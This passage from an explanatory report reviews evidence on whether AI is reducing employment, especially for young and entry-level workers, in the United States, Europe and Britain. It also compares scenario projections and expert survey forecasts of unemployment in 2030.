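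New graduates' pay has suffered too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. This shift may explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues see almost no change in base pay. An accounting graduate who takes a shop job earns less than an accountant, but the accountants who were hired earn the same as before. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, a rise of 1.6 points, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The national rate was 4.5 percent in November 2025 and 4.2 percent in June 2026.

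Slower pay growth may extend beyond graduates. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wages grew more slowly in occupations where people use Claude more, but they detected no effect on employment. Their data cover workers of all ages, so employment could still have fallen among young workers, who make up a small part of each occupation.

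### Whether AI is the cause

The job market for occupations exposed to AI was already weakening before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker was claiming benefits, for each state and each of 22 broad occupational groups. That chance is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in occupations like construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk in exposed occupations leveled off after ChatGPT's release, when AI use was spreading quickly.

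Rising interest rates are one likely reason. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, at the fastest pace in four decades, which made it more expensive for companies to finance expansion. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, they found a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. When they let exposed occupations respond more strongly to interest rates than others, that effect almost vanished. Studies that treat everything after November 2022 as the AI era can therefore attribute the effects of higher interest rates to AI.

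Other changes affected the same jobs at the same time. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling sharply. A US tax rule that took effect that year made companies spread the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it at once. This raised the immediate cost of employing a developer, but Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of how much it reduced employment.

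Unemployment claims are a poor measure of how graduates fare, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT. It was just as visible in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broadly difficult market for graduates. Some of their results do look like an AI effect. People whose first job was in a more exposed occupation earned a premium before December 2022, and about 70 percent of it has since disappeared.

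Frank and colleagues also found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills found work faster after ChatGPT's release than similar graduates. They compared graduates within the same field of study, so their result does not show how a computer science graduate fared against a nurse. The Census Bureau paper found that graduates with exposed majors did worse, but it made a different comparison. Frank and colleagues also left out anyone who found no job within three years.

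Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer the argument about timing in several ways. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the later fall was not just the end of a boom. The gap broadly remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, or for remote work and outsourcing, which can move jobs abroad. It also kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, though this is weaker evidence because credit is still expensive. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest slowdown in hiring to elevated interest rates and inflation.

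The causes probably differ by period. Interest rates and over-hiring are a good explanation for the weakness of exposed jobs in 2022 and 2023, and AI is a poor one because few companies were making serious use of it by then. AI is a more plausible cause of the widening gap among young workers in 2025 and 2026, but the data from Frank and colleagues cannot settle the question because their unemployment records end in October 2025 and their job records in December 2024.

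A better test is to compare employers that adopted AI with employers that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where government records cover every employee's pay and working hours. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they sent survey invitations about AI chatbots to 115,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and office clerks. In the second survey, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the researchers linked their answers to their official records up to December 2024.

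Pay and hours changed no differently for people who used chatbots than for similar people who did not. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard did find that early-career employment declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut more young workers, or hired fewer, than workplaces that did not. In Denmark, at least, the decline up to the end of 2024 does not seem to come from employers replacing beginners with chatbots.

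The comparison has two weaknesses. It covers the chatbots of 2024, which answered questions, and not the agents that companies began to use later, which can complete whole tasks. Adopters and non-adopters would also look the same if employers without AI had stopped hiring beginners too because they expected to need fewer of them. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment that makes this less likely. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

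American evidence on adopters points the other way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms that advertised for generative AI specialists with firms that did not, and found that junior employment fell at the adopters from 2023 onward. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment overall was already lagging behind senior employment by mid-2022. Firms that hire AI specialists may also have been planning to reorganize anyway, which can reduce junior jobs whether or not AI does the work.

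The Danish surveys also give early evidence of new tasks, which the extreme scenario assumes AI will not create. About 8 percent of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Among users whose employers promoted AI, the figure was about 17 percent. These figures do not give a new-task ratio, because nobody counted the tasks that disappeared, but they make a ratio of zero harder to believe.

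### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts. *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors* cites the firm's figures for January to September 2025, when employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI, 208,227 to economic conditions, and 293,753 to DOGE, the federal government's cost-cutting program. Employers therefore blamed AI for fewer than 2,000 cuts a month, while about 1.5 million Americans become unemployed in a normal month.

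According to Frank and colleagues, employers have since named AI in a growing share of announcements. They warn of "AI washing", in which managers blame AI for cuts they made because of weak sales or excessive hiring. Investors are likely to prefer a company that says it is modernizing to one that admits a mistake. This bias makes the count too high. But the count also leaves out what may be AI's main effect so far, because companies don't announce the vacancies they leave unfilled. According to SIEPR, human resources executives have reported that AI's effects appear more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

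### Why slower hiring barely moves the unemployment rate

If employers hire fewer young people, unemployment rises only if job losses don't fall in the same proportion, because the unemployment rate depends on the ratio of job loss to job finding. Suppose slower hiring cuts the monthly job-finding rate by a fifth, from 23 to 18.4 percent. If employers also dismiss fewer people, and fewer workers quit because they see few openings, the separation rate may fall by a fifth too, from 0.92 to 0.74 percent. The unemployment rate then stays at 3.8 percent, although job seekers take longer to find work.

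The official data for November 2026 partly fit this description. That month, 1.9 million people had been unemployed for less than five weeks, 623,000 fewer than a year earlier, so fewer people were entering unemployment. Another 1.9 million, or 28 percent of the unemployed, had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks.

Many young people whom employers don't hire never appear among the unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that they may stay in their current job, take a different one or go back to school. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and waits tables instead counts as employed. Young people who do count as unemployed are hard to connect with AI, because the household survey records their previous job, and newcomers have none. Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, but that result leaves out everyone who failed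 to get into one.

The group is also small. Americans aged 22 to 25 hold roughly 12 million jobs. If two-fifths of those are in the exposed occupations, the 19 percent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure amounts to about 1.1 million jobs. If everyone affected were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.7 percentage points higher. Many found other work or stayed in education, so the actual effect must be smaller, and a modest change in interest rates or immigration could hide it completely.

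### What the quiet data rule out

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent whose jobs have no measured exposure. The difference between the groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and McCrory's update in July gave the same result. However, they estimate that they would notice an effect only if unemployment rose by about 1 percentage point more in the exposed group than in the other. One percent of a quarter of the labor force is about 430,000 people, so they could have missed an effect of up to that size.

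Larger effects would show up in the data. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs, unemployment would jump from 3 to 43 percent among the most exposed quarter of workers and from 4 to 13 percent nationally. They could also detect a white-collar version of the recession after 2007, which would double the exposed group's rate from 3 to 6 percent. Employment data therefore rule out that AI has already caused a white-collar recession. They are also evidence against the expectation that companies would start replacing office staff in large numbers soon after the first capable models came out.

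The data give much less information about 2030. Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios from the same readings of AI use in mid-2026, so employment at that point is almost the same in each, and they write that "almost all of the divergence comes after 2027." Applying their formula for the number of cognitive workers the economy needs to their growth curves shows how slowly the scenarios separate:

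| Change in cognitive jobs needed since mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | less than −0.1% | −0.2% | −0.7% |
| Mid-2027 | −0.1% | −0.5% | −1.8% |
| Mid-2028 | −0.2% | −1.5% | −6.6% |
| Mid-2029 | −0.4% | −3.2% | −16% |
| Start of 2030 | −0.5% | −4.3% | −23% |

Employment in their simulation lags slightly behind these numbers.

Even in the extreme scenario, AI has removed only about 700,000 of roughly 100 million cognitive jobs by the end of 2026. If none of those workers found other work, unemployment would be 0.4 points higher. The actual rate fell by half a point over the past year. By mid-2027, the extreme scenario could raise unemployment by at most about 1.1 points. McCrory's forecast that AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027 could therefore be nearly right even if the economy is on the extreme path.

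The scenarios start slowly because AI did so little of the work in mid-2026. Doubling that share once affects few people, but doubling it repeatedly soon affects a great many. That growth may not continue, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the same uneventful data fit an economy in which AI never does more than a few percent of the work. Their scenarios show why current unemployment figures don't rule out the extreme path, but they give no reason to think it likely.

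This kind of argument can excuse any failed forecast if forecasters keep moving the date. That is harder to do with the scenarios because they imply numbers for particular years. If cognitive occupations still employ nearly the same share of workers in mid-2028 as in mid-2026, the extreme scenario will have failed.

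## How far projections for the United States apply to Europe and Britain

The 11.9 percent figure is for the United States. Anthropic presents its model as one of American jobs, growth and unemployment, and Korinek and colleagues took the normal flows into and out of unemployment from American data. Amodei's 10 to 20 percent was also a claim about American unemployment. A reader who wants a European figure has to convert an American one, and the result depends on the method.

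The simplest way to apply the extreme scenario to another country is to add AI's 8.1 percentage points to that country's current unemployment rate. It is just as defensible to multiply the country's ratio of job loss to job finding by 3.4, because unemployment depends on that ratio, which rises by that factor in the scenario. Multiplying gives a bigger rise where unemployment is already high.

| | Rate in late 2026 | Adding 8.1 points | Multiplying the ratio by 3.4 |
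|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Britain | 4.6% | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Euro area | 6.6% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| France | 8.3% | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| Spain | 10.3% | 18.4% | 28.2% |

Both columns use the American assumptions about how fast AI spreads and how employers react, so neither is a projection. For the euro area, the choice of method alone changes the result by nearly 5 points.

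### Projections made for other countries

Most official studies outside the United States measure exposure or productivity and do not forecast an unemployment rate. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, and that roughly half of those might benefit from it. Using a similar method later that year, Statistics Canada put 31 percent of Canadian employees in highly exposed jobs that would benefit little from AI, and 29 percent in exposed jobs that AI is more likely to help. The International Labour Organization, using a stricter definition, found in 2025 that 34 percent of employment in high-income countries had some exposure to generative AI. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, concluded the same year that the technology was more likely to help Australian workers than to replace them.

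Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which its member governments fund, estimated in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years, and as little as half as much in several other large economies. Korinek and colleagues place their modest scenario, in which unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point, in the same range as the OECD's estimates.

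Germany's Institute for Employment Research, part of the federal employment agency, projected in late 2025 that AI would eliminate or create about 1.6 million jobs over 15 years but leave total employment almost unchanged. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area wage growth to slow despite record low unemployment* (2026) reports that in March two senior economists at the European Central Bank, Oscar Arce and David Sondermann, expected euro area unemployment to fall further in the coming years. They also warned that the unemployment rate alone can mislead, because part of any weakness in the labour market now shows up in how many people are looking for work or changing jobs.

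British think tanks have published the most dramatic numbers. In 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research set out scenarios for a second wave of AI adoption in which Britain would lose between zero and 7.9 million jobs. The upper figure is more than a fifth of the labor force. The Tony Blair Institute estimated the same year that AI would displace 1 to 3 million private-sector jobs over several decades. It expected unemployment to rise by only the low hundreds of thousands at its peak, because the economy would create other jobs. Even 300,000 more unemployed people would add 0.8 percentage points to the British unemployment rate. The institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing capacity to AI developers. The National Foundation for Educational Research projected in 2025 that up to 3 million jobs in declining occupations could disappear by 2035. That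 figure covers every kind of automation, not just AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, paid for the work.

These British figures of up to 3 million differ less than they seem to. The Tony Blair Institute estimated the number of jobs lost over time, the educational researchers estimated the decline in particular occupations, and neither figure measures unemployment in 2030.

### Wages and dismissal rules

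European institutions affect how much unemployment results from lost work, most clearly through how quickly pay falls. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, slower cuts in office pay raised US unemployment to 15.2 percent but protected the pay of office workers who kept their jobs. Pay for people who work outside offices was 21 percent above the no-AI path, down from 34 percent. Slower pay cuts do great damage only if AI removes a lot of work. In the milder "substantial" scenario, they raised unemployment from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

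Collective agreements cover nearly all employees in France, Italy and Austria, about half in Germany, roughly a quarter in Britain and about one in eight in the United States. An agreement usually sets minimum pay for one to three years, so pay in much of the euro area should fall more slowly than in the United States, leading to higher unemployment but smaller pay losses. Coverage is only a rough guide, because many German agreements make pay more flexible by letting a struggling company pay less in exchange for a promise not to dismiss anyone.

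Dismissal rules affect how quickly employers lay off and hire staff. American employers can usually lay off staff at will, although federal law requires large firms to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. In Germany the legal notice period grows with service, up to seven months after 20 years, and in Britain it reaches 12 weeks after 12 years. If the law made it slow and expensive for the claims analyst's employer to lay off office staff, the company might keep many of them for a while and stop hiring. The analyst would keep her job, but the company would not hire a graduate to replace a departing colleague.

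Job protection has an ambiguous total effect on unemployment because it lowers both job loss and hiring, but it more clearly slows the response to a shock. Suppose that in a continental European country 0.6 percent of workers become unemployed each month and 8.5 percent of the unemployed find work, which gives an unemployment rate of 6.6 percent. After a shock, unemployment would cover half the distance to its new level in about seven months, compared with two and a half months at the American rates in the model. If job losses were concentrated in 2029, as in the extreme scenario, part of the resulting rise in European unemployment would therefore come after 2030.

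### Short-time work and benefits

Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, lets a company cut hours instead of jobs. The federal employment agency replaces 60 percent of the net pay an employee loses, or 67 percent for parents, and the employee still counts as employed. In 2009 German output fell by more than 5 percent and about 1.5 million people went on short time, but unemployment barely rose. Many European governments used similar schemes in 2020, when the unemployment rate stayed below 9 percent in the euro area but reached nearly 15 percent in the United States.

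The scheme is designed for work that will come back, and both of those slumps were short. If AI has taken over the work of a claims department, there are no hours to restore. German law has a second version for permanent job cuts, which pays people for up to 12 months while they retrain or look for another job. That delays unemployment by a year at most, unless the worker uses the year to change occupation.

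Unemployment benefits raise the measured unemployment rate. Most American states pay them for no more than 26 weeks, whereas Germany pays 60 percent of previous net earnings for a year, and for longer to older workers. More generous benefits let people search longer, and because recipients usually have to look for work to keep the money, they are still counted as unemployed. Benefits also sustain spending, which holds unemployment down if lost demand is the cause.

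### Adoption, office work and retirement

A country that adopts AI later will have lower unemployment in 2030, even if AI eventually affects it just as much. According to Eurostat, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year before. The share ranged from about 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. The American figure of 18 percent includes the smallest firms, which use AI least, so American firms of similar size are probably ahead. On the extreme path, the American economy would need 23 percent fewer office workers by the start of 2030, while a country six months behind would need 16 percent fewer and one 18 months behind about 7 percent fewer. The gap between Europe and the United States may not last, since SUERF's *AI and the euro area economy*, a policy note based on a speech by the ECB's Philip Lane, describes rapid adoption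 among European firms and workers, though with limited effects on employment so far.

A country's share of office work has little effect on the projected share of workers who must change occupation. Office work makes up 62 percent of employment in the United States, roughly 55 to 60 percent in the EU and closer to 70 percent in Britain, although the classifications differ. In the extreme scenario, 14.6 percent of all American workers have to move from office jobs to other occupations. The same formula gives 14.7 percent for a country where 55 percent work in offices and 13.7 percent where 70 percent do. A country with fewer office workers has less work for AI to take over, but it also has fewer office jobs for growth to add to, so a larger share of displaced workers have to leave office work.

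Retirement can absorb job losses without dismissals. Sondermann (2026) points out in *The euro area labour markets* that aging is already visible in the euro area's labor data. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, or nearly 9 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, and the share would be higher in an older workforce. Retirements at that rate would cover the whole loss of office jobs in the substantial scenario and about two-fifths of it in the extreme one. But this works only if employers leave the positions empty, which would again mean fewer openings for young people.

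### What happened to young Europeans after 2010

The years after 2010 test the idea that strict dismissal rules shift the harm of a slump onto people new to the job market. In 2013 about 24 percent of young people in the euro area's labor force were unemployed, twice the overall rate. In Spain and Greece the figure was above 55 percent. American youth unemployment had peaked at under 20 percent in 2010.

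In Spain, permanent employees were expensive to dismiss, so employers put about three in ten workers, many of them young, on temporary contracts and let those contracts run out when the economy collapsed. Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues (2012), in *Two-Tier Labour Markets in the Great Recession*, compared Spain with France, where unemployment had also been around 8 percent before the crisis. They estimated that Spain would have avoided about 45 percent of its rise in unemployment under French rules, which had a smaller gap in dismissal costs between permanent and temporary contracts. Spain restricted temporary contracts in 2022, so a new shock would not have exactly the same effect.

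Germany also protects permanent staff strongly, yet its youth unemployment rate in 2013 was below 8 percent. Its export industries recovered quickly, and its apprenticeships give employers a reason to take on beginners even when they are cautious about permanent hiring. The contrast with Spain suggests that strict job protection hurts young people most when they are the only ones without it.

Britain protects employees less than most of the continent does, but its youth unemployment is now higher than the euro area's. *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'* (Norman, 2026) reports a rate of 16.4 percent for people aged 16 to 24 in the three months to July, the highest in 11 years. So employers can shut out newcomers by not hiring them, even where dismissal laws are not strict. Britain is also due to cut the service required for protection against unfair dismissal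 from two years to six months in January 2027, which makes a bad hire somewhat riskier for an employer.

### Entry-level hiring in the euro area

*Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, an ECB study (Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva, 2026), puts the euro area's youth unemployment rate at 15.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6.3 percent overall. The youth rate was 2.4 times the overall rate, up from 2.1 times three years earlier. That ratio was also higher than in the crisis of 2013, although both rates are far lower now. The rate for people aged 25 to 29 hardly changed, from 8.9 to 9.0 percent.

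Between early 2023 and early 2026, employment of people aged 15 to 24 in Europe fell by 18.6 percent in information and communication technology, 5.3 percent in professional services and 3.1 percent in finance. The first figure is close to the 19 percent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States, but the European figure measures a fall in jobs across one industry, while the American one measures a gap between groups of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

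To separate AI from the business cycle, Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva estimated how youth employment normally moves with an industry's output and compared that estimate with actual youth employment. Youth employment is now close to the estimate in finance and professional services but clearly worse in technology. However, it is also worse than predicted in manufacturing, where AI is an unlikely cause, and the technology industry had hired unusually many young people in 2022 and 2023. Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva conclude that the evidence doesn't yet justify blaming generative AI or remote work. An ILO report supports this caution. According to Politis' *AI Threatens Entry-Level Jobs as Youth Unemployment Rises*, youth unemployment rose between 2023 and 2025 in eight of the world's eleven regions, and North Africa had one of the largest increases.

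Evidence from employers is mildly encouraging. Digital Watch's *ECB reports minor impact of AI on employment* describes how ECB economists compared 5,000 firms with and without AI and found no significant difference in job creation or cuts. Firms that used AI intensively were 4 percent more likely to hire. About 15 percent gave lower labor costs as a reason for adopting AI, and The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* reports that those firms tended to hire less and lay off more. Growing companies can afford both AI and new staff, so the average result may reflect which firms adopt AI. Still, the result is consistent with the Danish study, in which workplaces that promoted chatbots cut no more young workers than others.

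The ECB's survey also looked only a year ahead, and German firms looking further ahead are less optimistic. In a survey by the Ifo Institute, a Munich research center, more than a quarter expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to RTÉ's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*. If each of those firms cut a tenth of its staff and all firms were the same size, about 2.5 to 3 percent of jobs would be lost, which is closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one.

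### Entry-level hiring in Britain

British hiring has slowed, but unemployment has not risen. The Office for National Statistics counted 711,000 vacancies in the spring, according to Pound Sterling Live, when the unemployment rate was 4.9 percent. By September vacancies had fallen to 691,000, and unemployment was down to 4.6 percent in the third quarter. Claire Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in November that the market was cooling "mainly through less hiring rather than more firing". Norman adds that people under 25 now make up about 40 percent of the unemployed. Lombardelli named recent increases in the minimum wage as one cause.

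The best British evidence on AI and employment comes from job adverts. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, combines several measures of AI exposure into one score for each of 26 occupational groups. Online adverts fell by 15 percent in the most exposed third of occupations, 10 percent in the middle third and 6 percent in the least exposed. They fell by 23 percent in customer service and 22 percent in administrative work. The correlation between exposure and the growth of adverts was −0.70, and the scores match firms' reports of their own AI use.

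Schlicht still considers it too early to attribute the decline to AI. Finance, technology and professional services have the staff most exposed to AI, but they also moved furthest toward remote work in 2020 to 2022, which makes it harder to train beginners. British companies had over-hired after the pandemic and then faced increases in energy prices, the minimum wage and payroll taxes. Any of these could have made vacancies for office jobs fall more steeply. Even if AI caused the entire 9-point difference between the most and least exposed occupations, that figure would describe advertised jobs, and nobody knows how many people became unemployed as a result.

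In January 2026 Morgan Stanley, an investment bank with clients in the AI industry, reported that British companies using AI had cut a net 8 percent of their jobs because of it over the previous year, the largest loss among the five countries it surveyed. The bank surveyed only firms that had used AI for at least a year, in a handful of industries, so the figure is a poor guide to the whole country. The official count of employees on British payrolls fell by only 74,000, about a quarter of one percent, over the year to the spring.

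### Where the data run out

The United States has monthly payroll records that show age, occupation and employer together. Euro area evidence on young workers is mostly sorted by industry, which groups programmers with receptionists, and Schlicht found that the British pattern disappears when she sorts vacancies by industry instead of occupation. When the ECB examined whether AI had slowed job growth in particular occupations, it used American data. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026) reports that the bank's economists also warned that AI investment and the scale and timing of adoption differ too much between the United States and the euro area for easy comparison.

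A European version of the extreme scenario would depend most on two numbers: how much harder it is for an office worker to be hired outside offices, and how fast pay for office work falls when demand for it does. Korinek and colleagues chose both for the United States. Using their values for Italy or Sweden would give a precise answer, but no Italian or Swedish evidence would support those two inputs. European institutions do give reason to expect that people looking for their first job will be hurt first and that the unemployment rate will react late.

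Other shocks will also make the comparison harder by 2030. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November records an increase in interest rates to 4 percent and forecasts inflation of around 5 percent by mid-2027 because of energy prices. If British unemployment rises after that, expensive credit will be an obvious possible cause, and it discourages companies from hiring beginners just as AI might.

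## What economists and independent forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects from outside the AI companies come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose respondents spent about eight hours each on their predictions for 2030 and 2050. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public, and 38 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median economist expected 5.0 percent unemployment at the start of 2030, or 6.0 percent if AI advances rapidly. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), recommends the results as the best estimates anyone will have for some time.

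### How the survey worked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents first read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each one as the closest match to reality:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and could replace most of a customer service team. Robots load a dishwasher as fast as people do.
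- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, and robots can do nearly all household and factory work.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can match a human professional on cost and reliability. The descriptions cover what AI can do but not how much people use it.

Respondents then forecast the economy, first based on everything they believed and then assuming each level of progress in turn. For unemployment and participation, they gave low, middle and high estimates. They thought the true figure had a 10 percent chance of being below the low estimate and a 10 percent chance of being above the high one. The table shows the median answers for the start of 2030.

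| | Economists | AI industry and policy | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Unemployment, all things considered | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Low to high estimate | 3.0–7.8% | 3.1–8.3% | 3.5–8.7% | 3.1–6.5% |
| Unemployment, slow progress | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Unemployment, rapid progress | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
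| Low to high estimate, rapid progress | 3.5–9.9% | 3.9–10.8% | 3.5–11.0% | 3.5–8.7% |
| Participation, all things considered | 61.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation, rapid progress | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Karger and colleagues report company employees and policy researchers as one group, so separate unemployment forecasts for the employees are not available. Under rapid progress, the combined group expects unemployment to be one percentage point higher than the economists do. Its members' answers also vary more, with the middle half running from 4.9 to 9.9 percent, compared with 5.0 to 7.5 percent for the economists. A quarter of the group set their high estimate at 16 percent or more. Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent therefore has some support among people close to the industry, but mostly as an unlikely result of a scenario they already consider unlikely.

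All the groups expect young people to do worse than average. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 was 7.9 percent at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2030 is 9.5 percent. Under rapid progress, their forecast rises to 11.0 percent, and the AI group's is 14.0 percent.

The economists' high estimate for 2030 is 7.8 percent, meaning they see a 10 percent chance of a higher rate. That is about the risk the postwar record would suggest without AI, since US unemployment was above 7.8 percent in nine of the 79 Januaries from 1948 to 2026, or about one in nine. Under rapid AI progress their high estimate is 9.9 percent, so they see roughly a one-in-ten chance that unemployment reaches Amodei's lower figure in that scenario. They give the scenario itself a one-in-seven chance, which makes the combined probability about 1.4 percent, plus any chance that a deep recession pushes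 unemployment that high in the other two scenarios.

### Why six percent and not twelve

The economists' unemployment forecast under rapid progress is half the 11.9 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, even though they assumed better technology, including capable robots, which Anthropic's model leaves out. Timing explains a little of the difference, because the economists assumed these abilities for the end of 2030 but forecast unemployment for the beginning of that year.

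Slow adoption explains more of the economists' caution. In their written comments, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, chip supply and data centers limit how fast companies can put AI to work. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3 percent in 2024. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work, nine-tenths of it without a worker. The economists are also cautious about growth. They expect 3.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2030 under rapid progress and 2.0 percent under slow progress, which would make the economy about 6.5 percent larger in 2030 under rapid progress than under slow progress. In the extreme scenario, it is 32 percent larger than without AI.

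The economists surveyed also doubt that office work will shrink. The median economist expects business and analytical occupations to make up 21 percent of the labor force in 2030, whether or not AI advances rapidly, compared with 20.4 percent in 2025. This category is much narrower than the cognitive occupations in the Anthropic model. Economists expect fewer clerks and more health and care workers, but across 42 groups of occupations, Karger and colleagues found no sign that they expect less growth where exposure to AI is higher. The Anthropic model assumes that more exposed occupations will grow less.

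Much of the remaining difference is a matter of who counts as unemployed. In the Anthropic model nobody leaves the labor force, whereas the economists expect participation of 59.3 percent under rapid progress and 61.5 percent under slow progress. The effect on the unemployment rate is easy to work out:

1. With participation at 59.3 percent and unemployment at 6.0 percent, 55.7 percent of adults have a job.
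2. If participation had stayed at 61.5 percent with the same number of jobs, 90.6 percent of the labor force would be working.
3. The unemployment rate would then be 9.4 percent.

On that basis, rapid progress raises unemployment 4.4 percentage points above the 5.0 percent the economists expect under slow progress. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI adds 8.1 points. The economists expect a little more than half as much lost work under rapid progress, about 7.4 million jobs compared with 13.8 million. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions and treats everyone who leaves the labor force as if they would have kept looking for work. Some respondents thought AI might make people rich enough to stop working by choice, but economists put more emphasis on workers who give up because nobody wants their skills anymore.

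The 6.0 percent figure is the middle of a wide range. A quarter of the economists put their high estimate under rapid progress at 12 percent or more, so they consider the extreme scenario possible.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, reviewed forecasts of economic growth in October 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters mostly share the same ideas about how fast technologies spread and how easily machines can substitute for people, but some expect far more capable machines. If this is also why unemployment forecasts differ, better measurements of AI will gradually settle the argument. Such measurements will not help much if optimists and pessimists would expect different unemployment rates even from the same AI.

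Karger and colleagues tested this claim and came to the second conclusion. They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's low, middle and high estimates, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030, the shares are:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
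|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty, given a level of AI progress | 81.0% |
| Disagreement between economists, given a level of AI progress | 15.3% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level of progress will occur | 3.4% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level will occur | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from the uncertainty each economist reports, and the rest comes from disagreement between economists. Nearly all of that disagreement is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. The results for forecasts of economic growth are similar.

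A second survey by the same institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, supports this. It asked the same questions in February and March 2026 and included 54 economists. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20 percent, twice the 10 percent in the main survey, but their median forecast for participation under rapid progress was 59.7 percent, close to the main survey's 59.3 percent. The two groups had different members, but the group that thought rapid progress more likely was not more pessimistic about its effects.

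The level of AI progress explains little of the spread because these economists think rapid progress would add only one percentage point to unemployment. If they expected 11.9 percent unemployment under rapid progress and still gave that scenario a 14 percent chance, differences between the scenarios would account for about half of the variance instead of 4 percent. The result therefore describes what the respondents believe and does not prove that AI progress matters little.

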